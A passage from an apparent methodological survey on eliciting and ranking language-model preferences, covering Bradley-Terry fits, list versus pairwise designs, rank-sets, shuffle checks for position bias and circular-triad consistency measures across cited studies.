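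An accuracy of 94.4% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.89 (2 × 0.944 − 1) between the fitted order and the held-out choices. But most random pairs are easy, because two random options out of 150 are about 50 places apart on average and few are close neighbours. Many pairs are easier still because they can be decided by comparing the numbers of lives saved. Within a single group, the fitted scores rose almost perfectly with the number saved (mean Spearman correlation 0.9998). Accuracy was lowest for policies, which have no numbers to compare.

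Held-out accuracy also measures only how well a ranking predicts more choices of the same kind. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other text won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The corresponding figure for direct instructions to try hard was 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

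### What adaptive selection may bias

If the statistical model is right, researchers can use earlier answers to choose the next pairs without invalidating a maximum-likelihood fit. The likelihood depends on how the language model answered each pair, not on why the pair was chosen.

Simpler summaries of the data are misleading when the sample contains too many close pairs. A favourite option that is mostly compared with near-equals wins little more than half its comparisons, so its win rate no longer shows that it is a favourite. The language model also looks less decisive than it is. Circular triads look too common because three equally attractive options form one in a quarter of cases, while three widely spaced options almost never do. To report these figures, a researcher needs a separate random sample of pairs or triads.

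When the statistical model is wrong, the choice of pairs also affects the scores. Suppose a language model answers at random one time in ten and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry. If two options are six points apart, the better one wins about 95% of direct comparisons, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit to those comparisons gives a gap of 2.9 points. A fit to a chain of close pairs linking the same two options gives about 5.4 points, because random answers shrink each small gap by only a tenth. Both designs rank the options correctly but give different distances. That matters for Mazeika and colleagues, who use distances to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another.

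Later comparisons tend to correct early mistakes. If noise in the first round places an option too high, the procedure stops comparing it with its true neighbours because their estimated scores are too far apart. It compares the option with stronger ones instead, and losing to them lowers its score.

An optional last step in *Utility Engineering* is riskier. For pairs that the language model never answered, the researcher adds the fitted statistical model's confident predictions to the data as "pseudolabels" and refits. These labels contain no new information about the language model. Any measure of fit or transitivity that includes them partly measures how well the statistical model matches its own predictions, so researchers should compute such measures from real answers only.

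Adaptive selection can also do worse than random selection when it picks many pairs at once. Fathullah and Gales tested this on the 1,056 stories, adding 100 or 400 comparisons at a time. The older rule, which minimizes overall uncertainty, did clearly worse than random selection because it filled each batch with similar pairs. Selection by probability of reordering did much better. The random draw in Mazeika and colleagues' fourth step partly protects against this problem because it spreads each batch over all the eligible pairs.

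### Lists, pairs and pruning in a simulation

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) compared several ways of reducing the number of calls, using a simulation in which the true order was known. The paper studies slanted wording in news and social media, and each simulated item stands for a text. The 1,000 items had true scores from 1 to 1,000, spread evenly, in a bell curve, or in two clusters.

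In a simulated comparison, the chance that the item with the higher score wins depends on the gap Δ between the two scores:

P(correct) = 1/2 + 0.49 × (1 − e^(−Δ/τ)).

Haak and Schaer wanted their simulated judge to order two items correctly 80% of the time when they were 90 points apart. They set τ to 0.9, which gives 81% if Δ is in hundreds of points. On this reading, the judge is right 50.5% of the time for two items one point apart, and about 91% of the time for two random items from the even spread. In some runs, Haak and Schaer also shifted 50 or 200 of the items by 200 points in every comparison, to imitate a judge with fixed misconceptions. In a study of preferences, such shifts would be part of what the researcher wants to measure.

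The program paired items at random or by similar Elo scores, then computed final scores with both Elo and Bradley-Terry. Bradley-Terry gave the better ranking in every setting, and pairing similar items beat random pairing. The three most informative results are these:

| Method | Comparisons | Cost units | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 direct | 12,000 | 0.92 |
| Pairs with tail pruning | 4,759 direct | 4,759 | 0.89 |
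| Three rounds of ten-item lists | 13,500 implied | 1,500 | 0.93 |

A round of pairs divides the 1,000 items into 500 pairs, so 24 rounds make 12,000 comparisons, or 2.4% of the 499,500 possible pairs. A round of lists divides the items into 100 lists of ten, so three rounds make 300 lists. Each list implies 45 pairs, for a total of 13,500. Haak and Schaer count each list as five calls because it contains as much text as five pairs, so the 300 lists count as 1,500 calls. The lists used a fortieth as many actual calls as the pairs, or an eighth as many by Haak and Schaer's count.

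Tail pruning stops comparing the items at the top and bottom once their positions seem clear. After eight full rounds, which used 4,000 units, the program dropped 20% of the remaining items from each end after every round. The later rounds used only 759 units in total. Another variant, streak pruning, drops an item after a set number of wins or losses against different opponents. Both variants concentrate questions on the middle of the ranking. This helps researchers separate moderately slanted texts, but a study of preferences usually needs the most precision for a model's favourite and least favourite options, which pruning removes first.

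The simulated lists may have had too little noise. Haak and Schaer found that, for the same number of comparisons, implied pairs gave worse rankings than direct ones, as expected when pairs are not independent. Yet the best list design matched 12,000 direct comparisons. When ten options are nearly equal, one ranked list of them is worth only about 12 independent forced choices, so 300 lists would be worth about 3,700. The pruned design used more direct comparisons than that and reached only 0.89. This doesn't prove that the lists had too little noise, because the estimate of 12 does not hold for widely spaced options and pruning spreads its comparisons unevenly.

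Haak and Schaer do not explain how they add noise to the order of a simulated list. In their simulation, ordering a list is also no harder than comparing a pair, but a real language model may order ten texts less reliably than two.

The test with real models is encouraging but coarse. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini ranked 3,673 news sentences that experts had labelled as biased or unbiased, and any sentence that scored above the midpoint counted as biased. With GPT-5 nano and Bradley-Terry scores, 24 rounds of pairs classified 79.6% of the sentences correctly, and three rounds of lists classified 78.4% correctly. The difference is about 44 sentences, small enough to be due to chance. The lists took about 1,100 calls instead of 44,000. GPT-5 mini reached 80.3% with lists, compared with 78.0% when it judged each sentence directly.

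This test checks only whether each sentence lands in the correct half of the ranking, so a list that scrambled the order within each half would do just as well. Haak and Schaer could have tested the order itself on their second dataset, Reddit posts with labels on a continuous scale, but they ran no forced choices on it. GPT-5 mini's list-based scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.537 with the labels, close to the 0.542 from its direct judgments, while GPT-5 nano's list-based scores had a correlation of 0.346. Without forced choices from GPT-5 nano, we can't tell whether the lists or the model's judgment caused the lower figure. The savings from lists are real, but the claim that they lose no accuracy rests mainly on the simulation.

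### Reporting uncertainty about a rank

The uncertainty in an option's rank depends on how many other options have similar scores, so it can't be read from the error bar on the option's score alone, such as TrueSkill's σ. Suppose 3,600 tasks have scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each score is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction. That range contains about 570 other tasks for a task in the middle of the curve, and about 80 for a task two standard deviations above the middle.

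A better way to report a rank is to give the highest and lowest positions that the data allow. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, call this range a rank-set. They developed it for chatbots, combining a few human judgments with many from a language model. To find an option's rank-set, a researcher counts the options that are clearly better and the options that are clearly worse:

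highest position = 1 + number of options clearly better

lowest position = k − number of options clearly worse

where k is the total number of options. Two options are clearly different if the gap between their estimates is larger than √(χ² × V). V is again the variance of the estimated difference, and χ² is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. With enough data, there is at least a 95% chance that every option's true rank lies in its rank-set at the same time.

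The same rule works with Bradley-Terry scores. In the earlier example of four tasks, each compared pair had 30 calls, and the worths came out in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. Neighbouring tasks are between 2.2 and 2.4 standard errors apart. Testing each pair separately at the 95% level requires a gap of only 1.96 standard errors, so a researcher who did that would call the whole order settled. The joint rule for four options requires 3.08 standard errors, and only tasks at least two places apart differ by that much.

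| Task | Estimated rank | Rank-set |
|---|---|---|
| Limerick | 1 | 1–2 |
| Mortgage | 2 | 1–3 |
| Dinners | 3 | 2–4 |
| Temperatures | 4 | 3–4 |

The data therefore show that the limerick ranks above the dinners, but not whether it is the language model's favourite task. Separating every task from its neighbours in the ranking would take slightly more than twice as many calls.

Chatzi and colleagues' rule becomes far too cautious when there are many options. With 3,600 options, it would require a gap of about 61 standard errors. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% chance of error equally among all 6.5 million pairs, requires a gap of only about 5.8 standard errors. A researcher can use that threshold in the same two formulas.

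Chatzi and colleagues rank by win rate against a random opponent. This win rate is defined even if the choices contain circular triads, so their guarantee does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. But estimating it requires results against every opponent. A researcher who leaves out most pairs has to build rank-sets from fitted scores instead, and these sets account for noise and missing pairs only if the statistical model fits the data.

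Fathullah and Gales tried to measure the uncertainty of a whole ranking with a single number, the entropy of the estimated scores, which is higher when the scores are less certain. They tested whether it could pick out the rankings that agreed best with human ratings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.65 with most of their statistical models and 0.55 with the simplest. They attribute these weak results partly to judges' overconfident probabilities, which make the estimated scores look more certain than they are.

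## What language models do when asked to rank a list

Ranked lists save calls, but their order doesn't always reflect the model's preferences. A ranking is degenerate if it follows the order in which the prompt presented the options, or if it stays nearly the same whatever preferences the researcher asked the model to express. For example, a model given the five everyday tasks in the order mortgage, cover letter, limerick, temperatures, dinners might return that order or its reverse. This failure could not arise in Haak and Schaer's simulation, where short lists matched forced choices at an eighth of the cost, because the simulated judge ordered items by their true scores plus noise.

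Degenerate rankings can look perfectly stable. If a researcher sends the same prompt twenty times and the model copies the order of the list in the prompt each time, the answers are identical and every correlation between them is 1.

Batch ranking can also hide that a model is copying the order it was given. If a program sorts every list from highest to lowest score before each round, a model that copies the order confirms the previous round's scores, and the ranking seems to settle after one round. If the program shuffles each list instead, the same model returns random orders and the options end up with similar scores, though TrueSkill's σ, its uncertainty about each score, still shrinks.

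### A study that gave up on one-call rankings

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* studies how to choose political statements that most people can accept. For each topic, the study needed 100 simulated voters to rank 100 statements. GPT-5 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, played each voter from a description of an invented person's job, religion, politics and habits. Very different voters could produce very similar rankings. The researchers suggest that when the model has to rank too many statements at once, it falls back on a default such as the presentation order or its reverse.

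Forced choices between pairs of statements cost too much. Sorting 100 statements takes about 100 × log₂(100), or 664, comparisons per voter. At 500 tokens per comparison, 100 voters require about 33 million tokens, or $8.25. The full experiment needed 180 such sets of rankings, for a total of $1,485. Asking for the whole ranking in one call was cheapest, but the results were often degenerate, even with the most capable models available in March 2026. The researchers give no failure rate for this method.

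They then tested two other methods. In scoring, the model gives every statement a number in a single call, and a program sorts the numbers. In top-and-bottom ranking, the model picks its ten favourite statements and its ten least favourite, each in order. The program removes those 20 and repeats the question with the remaining 80, then with 60 and 40. In the fifth call, the model ranks all of the last 20. This method therefore takes 500 calls for a hundred voters if every answer is usable.

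The researchers ran both methods at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Method | Reasoning effort | Different rankings from 100 voters | Correlation with presentation order | Calls | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom | Minimal | 79 | 0.029 | 1,307 | 3.3 |
| Top and bottom | Low | 98 | 0.043 | 567 | 11.1 |
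| Top and bottom | Medium | 100 | 0.033 | about 500 | about 30 |
| Scoring | Minimal | 99 | −0.126 | 178 | 8.9 |
| Scoring | Low | 100 | −0.987 | 100 | 16.0 |
| Scoring | Medium | 98 | −0.952 | about 100 | about 30 |

At low effort, scoring produced 100 different rankings, but they almost exactly reversed the presentation order. If two rankings each have a Spearman correlation of −0.987 with the same presentation order, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.987² − 1, or about 0.95. This failure is easy to miss when counting different rankings, because swapping two statements is enough to make a ranking different. More reasoning didn't help, since scoring followed the reversed order far more closely at low and medium effort than at minimal effort.

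Top-and-bottom ranking had almost no correlation with the presentation order. Its main problem was invalid answers, such as rankings that listed a statement twice or used a nonexistent code. The program retried these up to 20 times. Retries accounted for 807 calls at minimal effort, more than half the total, but only 67 at low effort. The researchers chose low effort, whose rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.802 with those from medium effort. They did not compare two runs at the same effort, so we can't tell how much of the difference between low and medium effort is random variation between runs.

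The 79 different rankings at minimal effort suggest a problem, because voters with real differences would almost never put 100 statements in exactly the same order. The duplicates probably reflect some default, even though the correlation with the presentation order was only 0.029. This correlation can miss copying when a ranking is assembled from several calls. For example, if a model always filled its top ten with the first ten statements in the prompt and its bottom ten with the next ten, the assembled ranking would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.16 with the original presentation order. Checking each call separately would reveal the copying.

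The researchers also removed single statements from finished rankings and tried several ways of putting them back. Repeating the top-and-bottom procedure placed the statements closest to their original positions, closer than forced-choice comparisons with every other statement did. But the same procedure had produced the original rankings, so the test favoured it.

All these rankings express the preferences of invented people. This made degeneracy easier to notice, because 100 different people should produce different rankings. When a study measures a model's own preferences, the model should give much the same ranking every time, so a default order would look like a strong preference.

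### Picking from both ends

Top-and-bottom ranking takes fewer calls and fewer descriptions when the model picks more options per call. Picking k from each end of a list of n options takes about n/(2k) calls. For 100 options, picking ten from each end takes five calls, which contain 300 descriptions in total (100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20). Picking one from each end takes 50 calls and 2,550 descriptions, more than twice as many descriptions as merge sort, which needs at most 573 forced choices, or 1,146 descriptions.

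Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the one-from-each-end version on search results in *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*. Many search systems use a language model to reorder the passages that a search engine finds. Much of the recent evidence on ranked lists comes from this field because people have already judged which passages are relevant. The usual score, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top of the ranking.

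Nine models ranked 100 passages for each search query. Picking both the best and the worst passage each time used half as many tokens as picking only the best, and its average nDCG was slightly lower, at 0.541 compared with 0.552. Picking only the worst passage each time scored 0.515. That method fills the top places last, after its mistakes have accumulated, and nDCG gives those places the most weight, so the lower score doesn't show that models are bad at finding the worst passage.

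The choice of model mattered more. On the top ten places, the search engine's original order scored 0.493. The smallest model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, lowered that to 0.401 when it picked from both ends, while the largest, Qwen3.5 27B, raised it to 0.719.

Picking from both ends still requires the model to choose from the full list in the first call, which decides the very top and bottom of the ranking. Those positions usually matter most in a study of preferences. The method mainly reduces how much the model has to write in one answer. In *Finding Common Ground*, the model had to write 20 codes at a time instead of 100.

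### Two studies that point in opposite directions

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, found forced choices more consistent than ranked lists, even when the lists were very short. Sato asked GPT-5 nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 mini, which facts would make the most interesting basis for a prediction. For example, it is more interesting to guess whether an office is occupied from the humidity than from whether the lights are on. Sato produced 20 rankings with each method and measured how well they agreed:

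| Prediction | Facts to rank | Kendall's tau, forced choices | Kendall's tau, one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the office occupied? | 5 | 0.854 | 0.615 |
| Which paper will get more citations? | 7 | 0.766 | 0.689 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to lists, because each ranking from forced choices combines several calls and each direct ranking comes from one. Averaging several lists would make the results more consistent. If the errors in different lists are independent and two lists have an average Spearman correlation of r, then two averages of m lists each have a correlation of about

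mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For the office data, r was 0.707, so averages of five lists would have a correlation of about 0.92. Sato's figure for forced choices was also 0.92, but comparing every pair of five facts just once takes ten calls.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Independent Automated Problem Formulation via LLMs for High-Cost Simulation-Driven Design*, reached the opposite conclusion. A model read an engineer's requirements and the simulated performance of 15 antenna designs, then ranked the designs by how well they met the requirements. Ranking them all in one call gave a Spearman correlation of 0.864 with a reference ranking, took 98 seconds and cost $0.02. Asking about all 105 pairs gave a correlation of 0.854, took 42 minutes and cost $0.47.

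Elsewhere in the study, "reference ranking" means an order that a language model wrote out as a list. If it means the same here, the comparison favours lists. Another test avoids this problem by using rankings from people, who ordered the same 15 designs for 30 sets of requirements. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with GPT-5's and 0.80 with GPT-5 mini's.

The two studies probably disagree partly because the antenna study used larger models, but the difference in subject matter probably explains more. Antenna designs have measured properties, so some orders are clearly better than others, and the antenna prompt included an example of an expert's ranking. No external measure settles which fact is more interesting, and the model may have no firm order for them. List length can't explain the disagreement, because the study with longer lists got the better result.

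Sato checked whether repeated rankings agreed with each other, while Li, Wang and colleagues checked whether rankings agreed with a reference. Research on a model's preferences is closer to Sato's study because it has no outside reference to check against.

### What happens as lists get longer

Models can fail to rank long lists. *RLPO* (2026) tested rankings of 10 to 50 reviews. One method that writes out a ranked list did much worse with 20 and 30 reviews. With 50, it couldn't reliably produce a complete ranking and often left reviews out. Researchers can detect missing options automatically, but they can't do the same for a complete list in a meaningless order.

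Larger models handle long lists better. Li, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of ranking 100 passages. In one, the model repeatedly picked the best of all the remaining passages. In the other, it sorted the passages by repeatedly picking the best of three. With Qwen3.5 2B, the top ten places scored 0.549 with the long list and about 0.63 with the short ones. With Ministral3 14B, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.713 and 0.708.

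A ranking's score also depends on how a researcher reads it from the model. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) had a model rank 100 passages in one go. The ranking the model wrote out scored 0.428, one based on the probabilities it assigned scored 0.365, and one based on its attention (internal weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the others) scored 0.457.

Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, tested some of the newest models in November. Decision models return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Gruber asked which of up to 100 passages was the most relevant to a query and ranked the passages by their probabilities. One run kept the search engine's order, and another shuffled the passages. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the search engine's order alone scored 0.679. The models scored as follows:

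| Model | Search engine's order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Decision 1 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.782 | 0.793 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 0.525 | 0.180 |

Drex Max scored 0.793 when it judged passages one at a time, so it could recognize relevant ones but could not pick them out of a long list. Gemini Decision 1 and GPT-6 Luna handled 100 shuffled options without any loss, so long lists do not make every model's rankings degenerate.

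Shorter lists usually reduced the problem. In a pilot with 20 passages per query, shuffling changed the scores of three models by at most 0.016. But on three sets of German documents, also with 20 candidates per query, shuffling lowered the score of Perplexity Decider v1.3 by about 0.02, nearly as much as on some sets with 100 candidates.

GPT-6 Luna rounds its probabilities so heavily that the 100 passages for a SciFact query get only four or five different scores. Gruber's main runs kept tied passages in their original order, and for 32% of the SciFact queries the top ten was identical to the search engine's. A researcher who ranked preferences this way could get a ranking that largely repeats the original order, even if the model ignored that order. Breaking ties at random or reporting them as ties avoids this.

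When a language model ranks search results, following the original order does little harm, because the search engine has already put most of the relevant passages near the top. But the order of options in a preference study is arbitrary, so any influence it has on the model's ranking is an error.

### A shuffle check

A researcher can test for copying with a few extra calls:

1. Shuffle the options, give them new random labels, and ask for a ranking in a new conversation. Do this ten times.
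2. Compute the Spearman correlation between each answer and the order in which its own prompt presented the options. Call the average a.
3. Compute the correlation between every two answers, which makes 45 pairs. Call the average b.
4. Send one of the ten prompts several more times without reshuffling it, and compute the average correlation c between the answers.

| a | b | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
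| Near 1 or −1 | Near 0 | The model copies or reverses the presentation order |
| Near 0 | High | The model has a stable order, from a preference or another default |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | The answers are mostly noise, or the options are nearly tied |
| Moderate | Moderate | The model mixes a stable order with position bias |

The values of a and b can also be used to estimate how much each influence matters. If each answer is a weighted mixture of a fixed order, the presentation order and random noise, the presentation order accounts for roughly a² of the variation in the answers, the fixed order for b, and noise for the rest. If 25 tasks give a = 0.4 and b = 0.7, the shares are 16%, 70% and 14%. Because the shuffles are random, position effects tend to cancel when the researcher averages the ten rankings. By the formula for averaged lists, their average would have a correlation of about 0.96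 with the average of ten new rankings. The ten rankings take ten calls, compared with 300 for asking about every pair once.

Step 4 tests whether this simple mixture is a good description. If it is, c should be close to a² + b, which is 0.86 in the example. A much higher c means that the order of the list affects the answers in a way that a doesn't measure. For instance, a can be zero for a model that favours both ends of the list over the middle. Averaging the final ranks of the items that started in each position would reveal this, because every position in a list of 25 would average 13 if position had no effect. The ten separate correlations behind a are also worth checking, because their average is near zero for a model that copies the order half the time and reverses it half the time.

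Chance alone produces some correlation with the presentation order. If position has no effect, the standard error of a is 1/√(m(n − 1)) for n options and m shuffles. For ten shuffles, this is about 0.06 with 25 options and 0.16 with five. Batch ranking already supplies plenty of data for this part of the check, as long as the program shuffles each list and records the order. With a hundred lists of five, the standard error falls to 0.05.

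In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested three small open models that ranked films and books for users. They shuffled each list of 25 items 20 times. The average Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, which means that the rankings from two shuffles differed, on average, in the order of 15% to 21% of pairs. The researchers computed the rankings from the models' probabilities, without random sampling, so the order of the list caused all of these differences.

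Averaging three shuffles raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Picking one favourite at a time and reshuffling the remaining items raised it further, to between 0.76 and 0.83, but took 25 sequential calls. On the film data, another method evened out each position's chance of reaching the top five, but the tau between its answers was below 0.13. A method therefore needs a high *b* as well as an *a* near zero.

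A model's rankings can correlate steadily with an outside reference and still differ from one another. Li, Wang and colleagues shuffled their 15 antenna designs five times, and the correlation with the reference stayed close to 0.85. This rules out the model having copied the order it was given, because a random order of 15 items has an average correlation of zero with any reference. But two rankings that each have a correlation of 0.85 with the same reference can have a correlation with each other as low as 0.45. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) found that five models whose ranking quality differed by at most 0.01 differed more in consistency. When the researchers reshuffled the passages and kept those that scored above a cutoff, the overlap between the kept sets ranged from 0.66 for one model to 0.84 for another.

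A low b doesn't always mean the model ranks badly. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, had GPT-4 rank seven chatbot answers five times in shuffled order. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first every time, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last every time. Devine suggests that many of the answers were about equally good.

The shuffle check cannot detect a default order unrelated to position. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) found that when AI agents predicted how experimental results would rank, they tended to order items by a number that differed between them, such as temperature or concentration. Even when the measured results were almost unrelated to that number, 30% of the agents' rankings had a correlation of at least 0.9 with it. Different agents also agreed with each other more than with the measurements, so agreement between models doesn't rule out a default order.

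A researcher can check for a default order by also asking the model to rank the same options by something else, such as how long each task would take. If that ranking nearly matches the preference ranking, the model may be using the same default order for both questions, or it may really prefer short tasks. Adding a few long tasks that the model is known to choose over short ones would help separate the two explanations.

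## When choices do not fit any single ranking

Forced choices can contradict each other. The simplest contradiction is a circular triad, in which A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. The number of circular triads measures how far a set of choices is from fitting one ranking.

### Counting circular triads

Suppose a model chooses once between each pair of the five everyday tasks:

| Task | Tasks it beats | Wins |
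|---|---|---|
| Limerick | Mortgage, dinners, cover letter | 3 |
| Mortgage | Dinners, cover letter, temperatures | 3 |
| Dinners | Cover letter, temperatures | 2 |
| Cover letter | Temperatures | 1 |
| Temperatures | Limerick | 1 |

In a consistent triple, exactly one option beats both of the others. In a circular triad, no option does. An option with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so the sum of this number over all options is the number of consistent triples. The remaining triples are circular:

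T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2.

Five tasks form ten triples. Win counts of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 give 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 consistent triples, so the other three are circular triads.

In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the coefficient of consistency, ζ (zeta), which compares this count with the largest possible one:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max.

T_max, the largest possible number of circular triads among n options, is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. Five options can have at most five circular triads, so three circular triads give ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. ζ ranges from 0, when there are as many circular triads as possible, to 1, when there are none.

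One answer causes all three circular triads in the example. If the model had picked the limerick over the temperatures, its choices would fit the order in the table exactly. In an otherwise perfect ranking, reversing the choice between two options d places apart creates d − 1 circular triads, so reversing the choice between neighbours creates none and results in a different ranking.

In a complete design, where every pair is compared, checking triples is enough to detect any longer loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B, and C form a circular triad; if A beats C, then A, C, and D do.

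A ζ of 0.4 is very weak evidence of a preference when there are only five options. Answering by coin flip would give an average ζ of 0.5, and 70% of random sets of answers would score 0.4 or higher. As the number of options grows, ζ approaches 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. Coin flips make a quarter of triples circular on average, so with many options they give a ζ near 0. In Autenrieth's 144 teaching scenarios, 0.22% of the sampled triples were circular, which corresponds to a ζ of about 0.99.

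### What lists and missing pairs hide

A single list cannot contain a circular triad. Suppose a model firmly prefers the limerick to the mortgage, the mortgage to the dinners, and the dinners to the limerick. In forced choices it picks the preferred task nearly every time, and the contradiction is obvious. In a list it has to break the loop somewhere. If it breaks the loop at each of the three places equally often, it writes these lists:

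1. Limerick, mortgage, dinners
2. Mortgage, dinners, limerick
3. Dinners, limerick, mortgage

Each preferred task now ranks higher in only two out of three lists. A model that switched between three consistent orderings would write the same lists, so the researcher could not tell from them which kind of model had written them.

Batch ranking hides fewer circular preferences, because separate lists can contradict each other. The design described earlier for 25 options uses 30 lists of five, and any two options appear together on exactly one list. Of the 2,300 possible triples of options, 300 fall within a single list and so cannot be circular. The other 2,000 can be, because their three pairs come from three different lists. But lists may also contradict each other because the other options on each list influenced the model.

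Missing pairs also hide circular triads. If a researcher asks about a random share p of the pairs, only about p³ of the triples have all three pairs and can be checked. With 25 options and a tenth of the pairs, that leaves two or three triples. Larger sets can provide many more. A random selection of 90,000 pairs from Anthropic's 3,600 tasks would complete about 21,000 triples, which is a tiny share of the 7.8 billion but enough to estimate r well.

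Asking about pairs in blocks produces many more complete triples than asking about random pairs. Wang and colleagues' block design has 2,400 complete triples in its 900 pairs of questions, whereas 900 random pairs would contain about 120.

Rating systems hide circular triads even when every pair has been compared. A Bradley-Terry fit to the five-task table gives finite scores, with the limerick and the mortgage tied for first, but the ranking does not show that the table contains three circular triads.

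### Strong stochastic transitivity

Circular triads are a coarse test for repeated choices, because they depend only on which option wins each pair. Strong stochastic transitivity also takes the probabilities into account. It requires that whenever P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k) are both at least 1/2,

P(i ≻ k) ≥ max(P(i ≻ j), P(j ≻ k)).

Suppose a model picks the limerick over the mortgage 70% of the time and the mortgage over the dinners 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick the limerick over the dinners at least 80% of the time, while weak stochastic transitivity requires only 50%. If the model does so 60% of the time, its majority choices still fit a ranking, but the rate is 20 percentage points below what the strong condition requires.

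Every statistical model with one score per option and independent, identical noise implies the strong condition. In these models, the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between the limerick and the dinners is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either of them, and the probability for that pair must be at least as high as for either of the other pairs.

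Mazeika and colleagues give each option its own variance instead of assuming identical noise, so their model allows violations of the strong condition. Suppose the limerick, the mortgage and the dinners have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The mortgage beats the dinners 92% of the time, but the limerick beats the dinners only 74% of the time because its appeal varies so much. The limerick still beats each of the others more than half the time. A violation of the strong condition therefore rules out a single set of scores with identical noise, but it doesn't always rule out a single ordering.

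### Consistency within a run and agreement between runs

A researcher can also ask all the questions twice and compare the two rankings. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that agreement between runs and consistency within a run are separate properties. A judge that answered each run's questions according to a new random order would have a ζ of 1 every time, but its rankings would be unrelated. A judge that gave the same contradictory answers in every run would have a low ζ but identical rankings.

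One study compared three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering. The models judged which of two households was more likely to need homeless services again, or which of two patients an emergency department should see first. These are judgments about other people's needs, so the results are only indirect evidence of the models' own preferences.

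The household records came from St. Louis and covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The patient records covered 500 emergency visits. In each run, a model compared a random 40% of the pairs, and a Markov chain method turned its answers into a ranking. Each model did two runs with separate random selections of pairs. The table gives the average ζ within the runs and Kendall's tau between their rankings:

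| Data | ζ, Llama | ζ, DeepSeek | ζ, Qwen | Tau, Llama | Tau, DeepSeek | Tau, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young people | 0.917 | 0.851 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.887 | 0.925 |
| Families | 0.867 | 0.815 | 0.793 | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.930 |
| Emergency patients | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

For single adults, Llama again had the highest ζ, at 0.929, and Qwen the highest tau.

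Llama's lead in ζ is solid, since it appears in all four datasets and each model's ζ changed by less than 0.01 between runs in the table. For families, the ζ scores mean that about 3.4% of Llama's triples were circular, compared with 5.2% of Qwen's. Qwen's lead in tau is much less certain. It is clear for families but only about 0.001 before rounding for young people and for emergency patients, and each tau comes from a single pair of runs.

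Agreement between runs also depends on the amount of data. Pokharel and colleagues simulated judges that followed Bradley-Terry with evenly spaced scores. When ζ was 0.5, the tau between two complete runs was about 0.55 for 20 options and 0.79 for 100, because each option had more comparisons in the larger set. In a second simulation, they kept one set of answers for 30 options and varied the share of pairs used. The estimate of ζ stayed near 0.86, but the tau between two random selections was only about 0.55 when each contained a fifth of the pairs.

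In the real data, the share of circular triads stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. Pokharel and colleagues take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry with evenly spaced scores, which predicts that the share falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of cases. But they varied the number of cases by taking random subsets of the same data. A random subset has on average the same share of circular triads as the full set, whatever process produced the answers, so the share would have stayed about the same for a Bradley-Terry judge too.

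The same fact supports their practical advice, which is to pick 30 options at random, ask about all 435 pairs, and estimate the share of circular triads from the 4,060 triples before paying for a full study. If ζ is high but two rankings disagree, the study probably needs more comparisons. If ζ is low, their conclusion that more data will not help holds for stable contradictions but not for random ones. A researcher can tell the two apart by repeating each question in both orders and counting circular triads among the majority answers.

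### A test against any single set of scores

Chawla and colleagues repeated their questions often enough to test strong stochastic transitivity directly. Seven open models answered four kinds of question: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. Each kind of question covered 50 items, or 1,225 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

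The test works as follows:

1. For each item, compute the average probability of winning against all the others, and order the items by it.
2. For every three items in that order, find how far the probability of picking the first over the third falls below the larger of the other two probabilities. Count it as zero if it doesn't fall below. The average over all triples is the deficit.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the result of each pair from the difference between the two items' average win rates. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls and gives 1/2 when the difference is zero.
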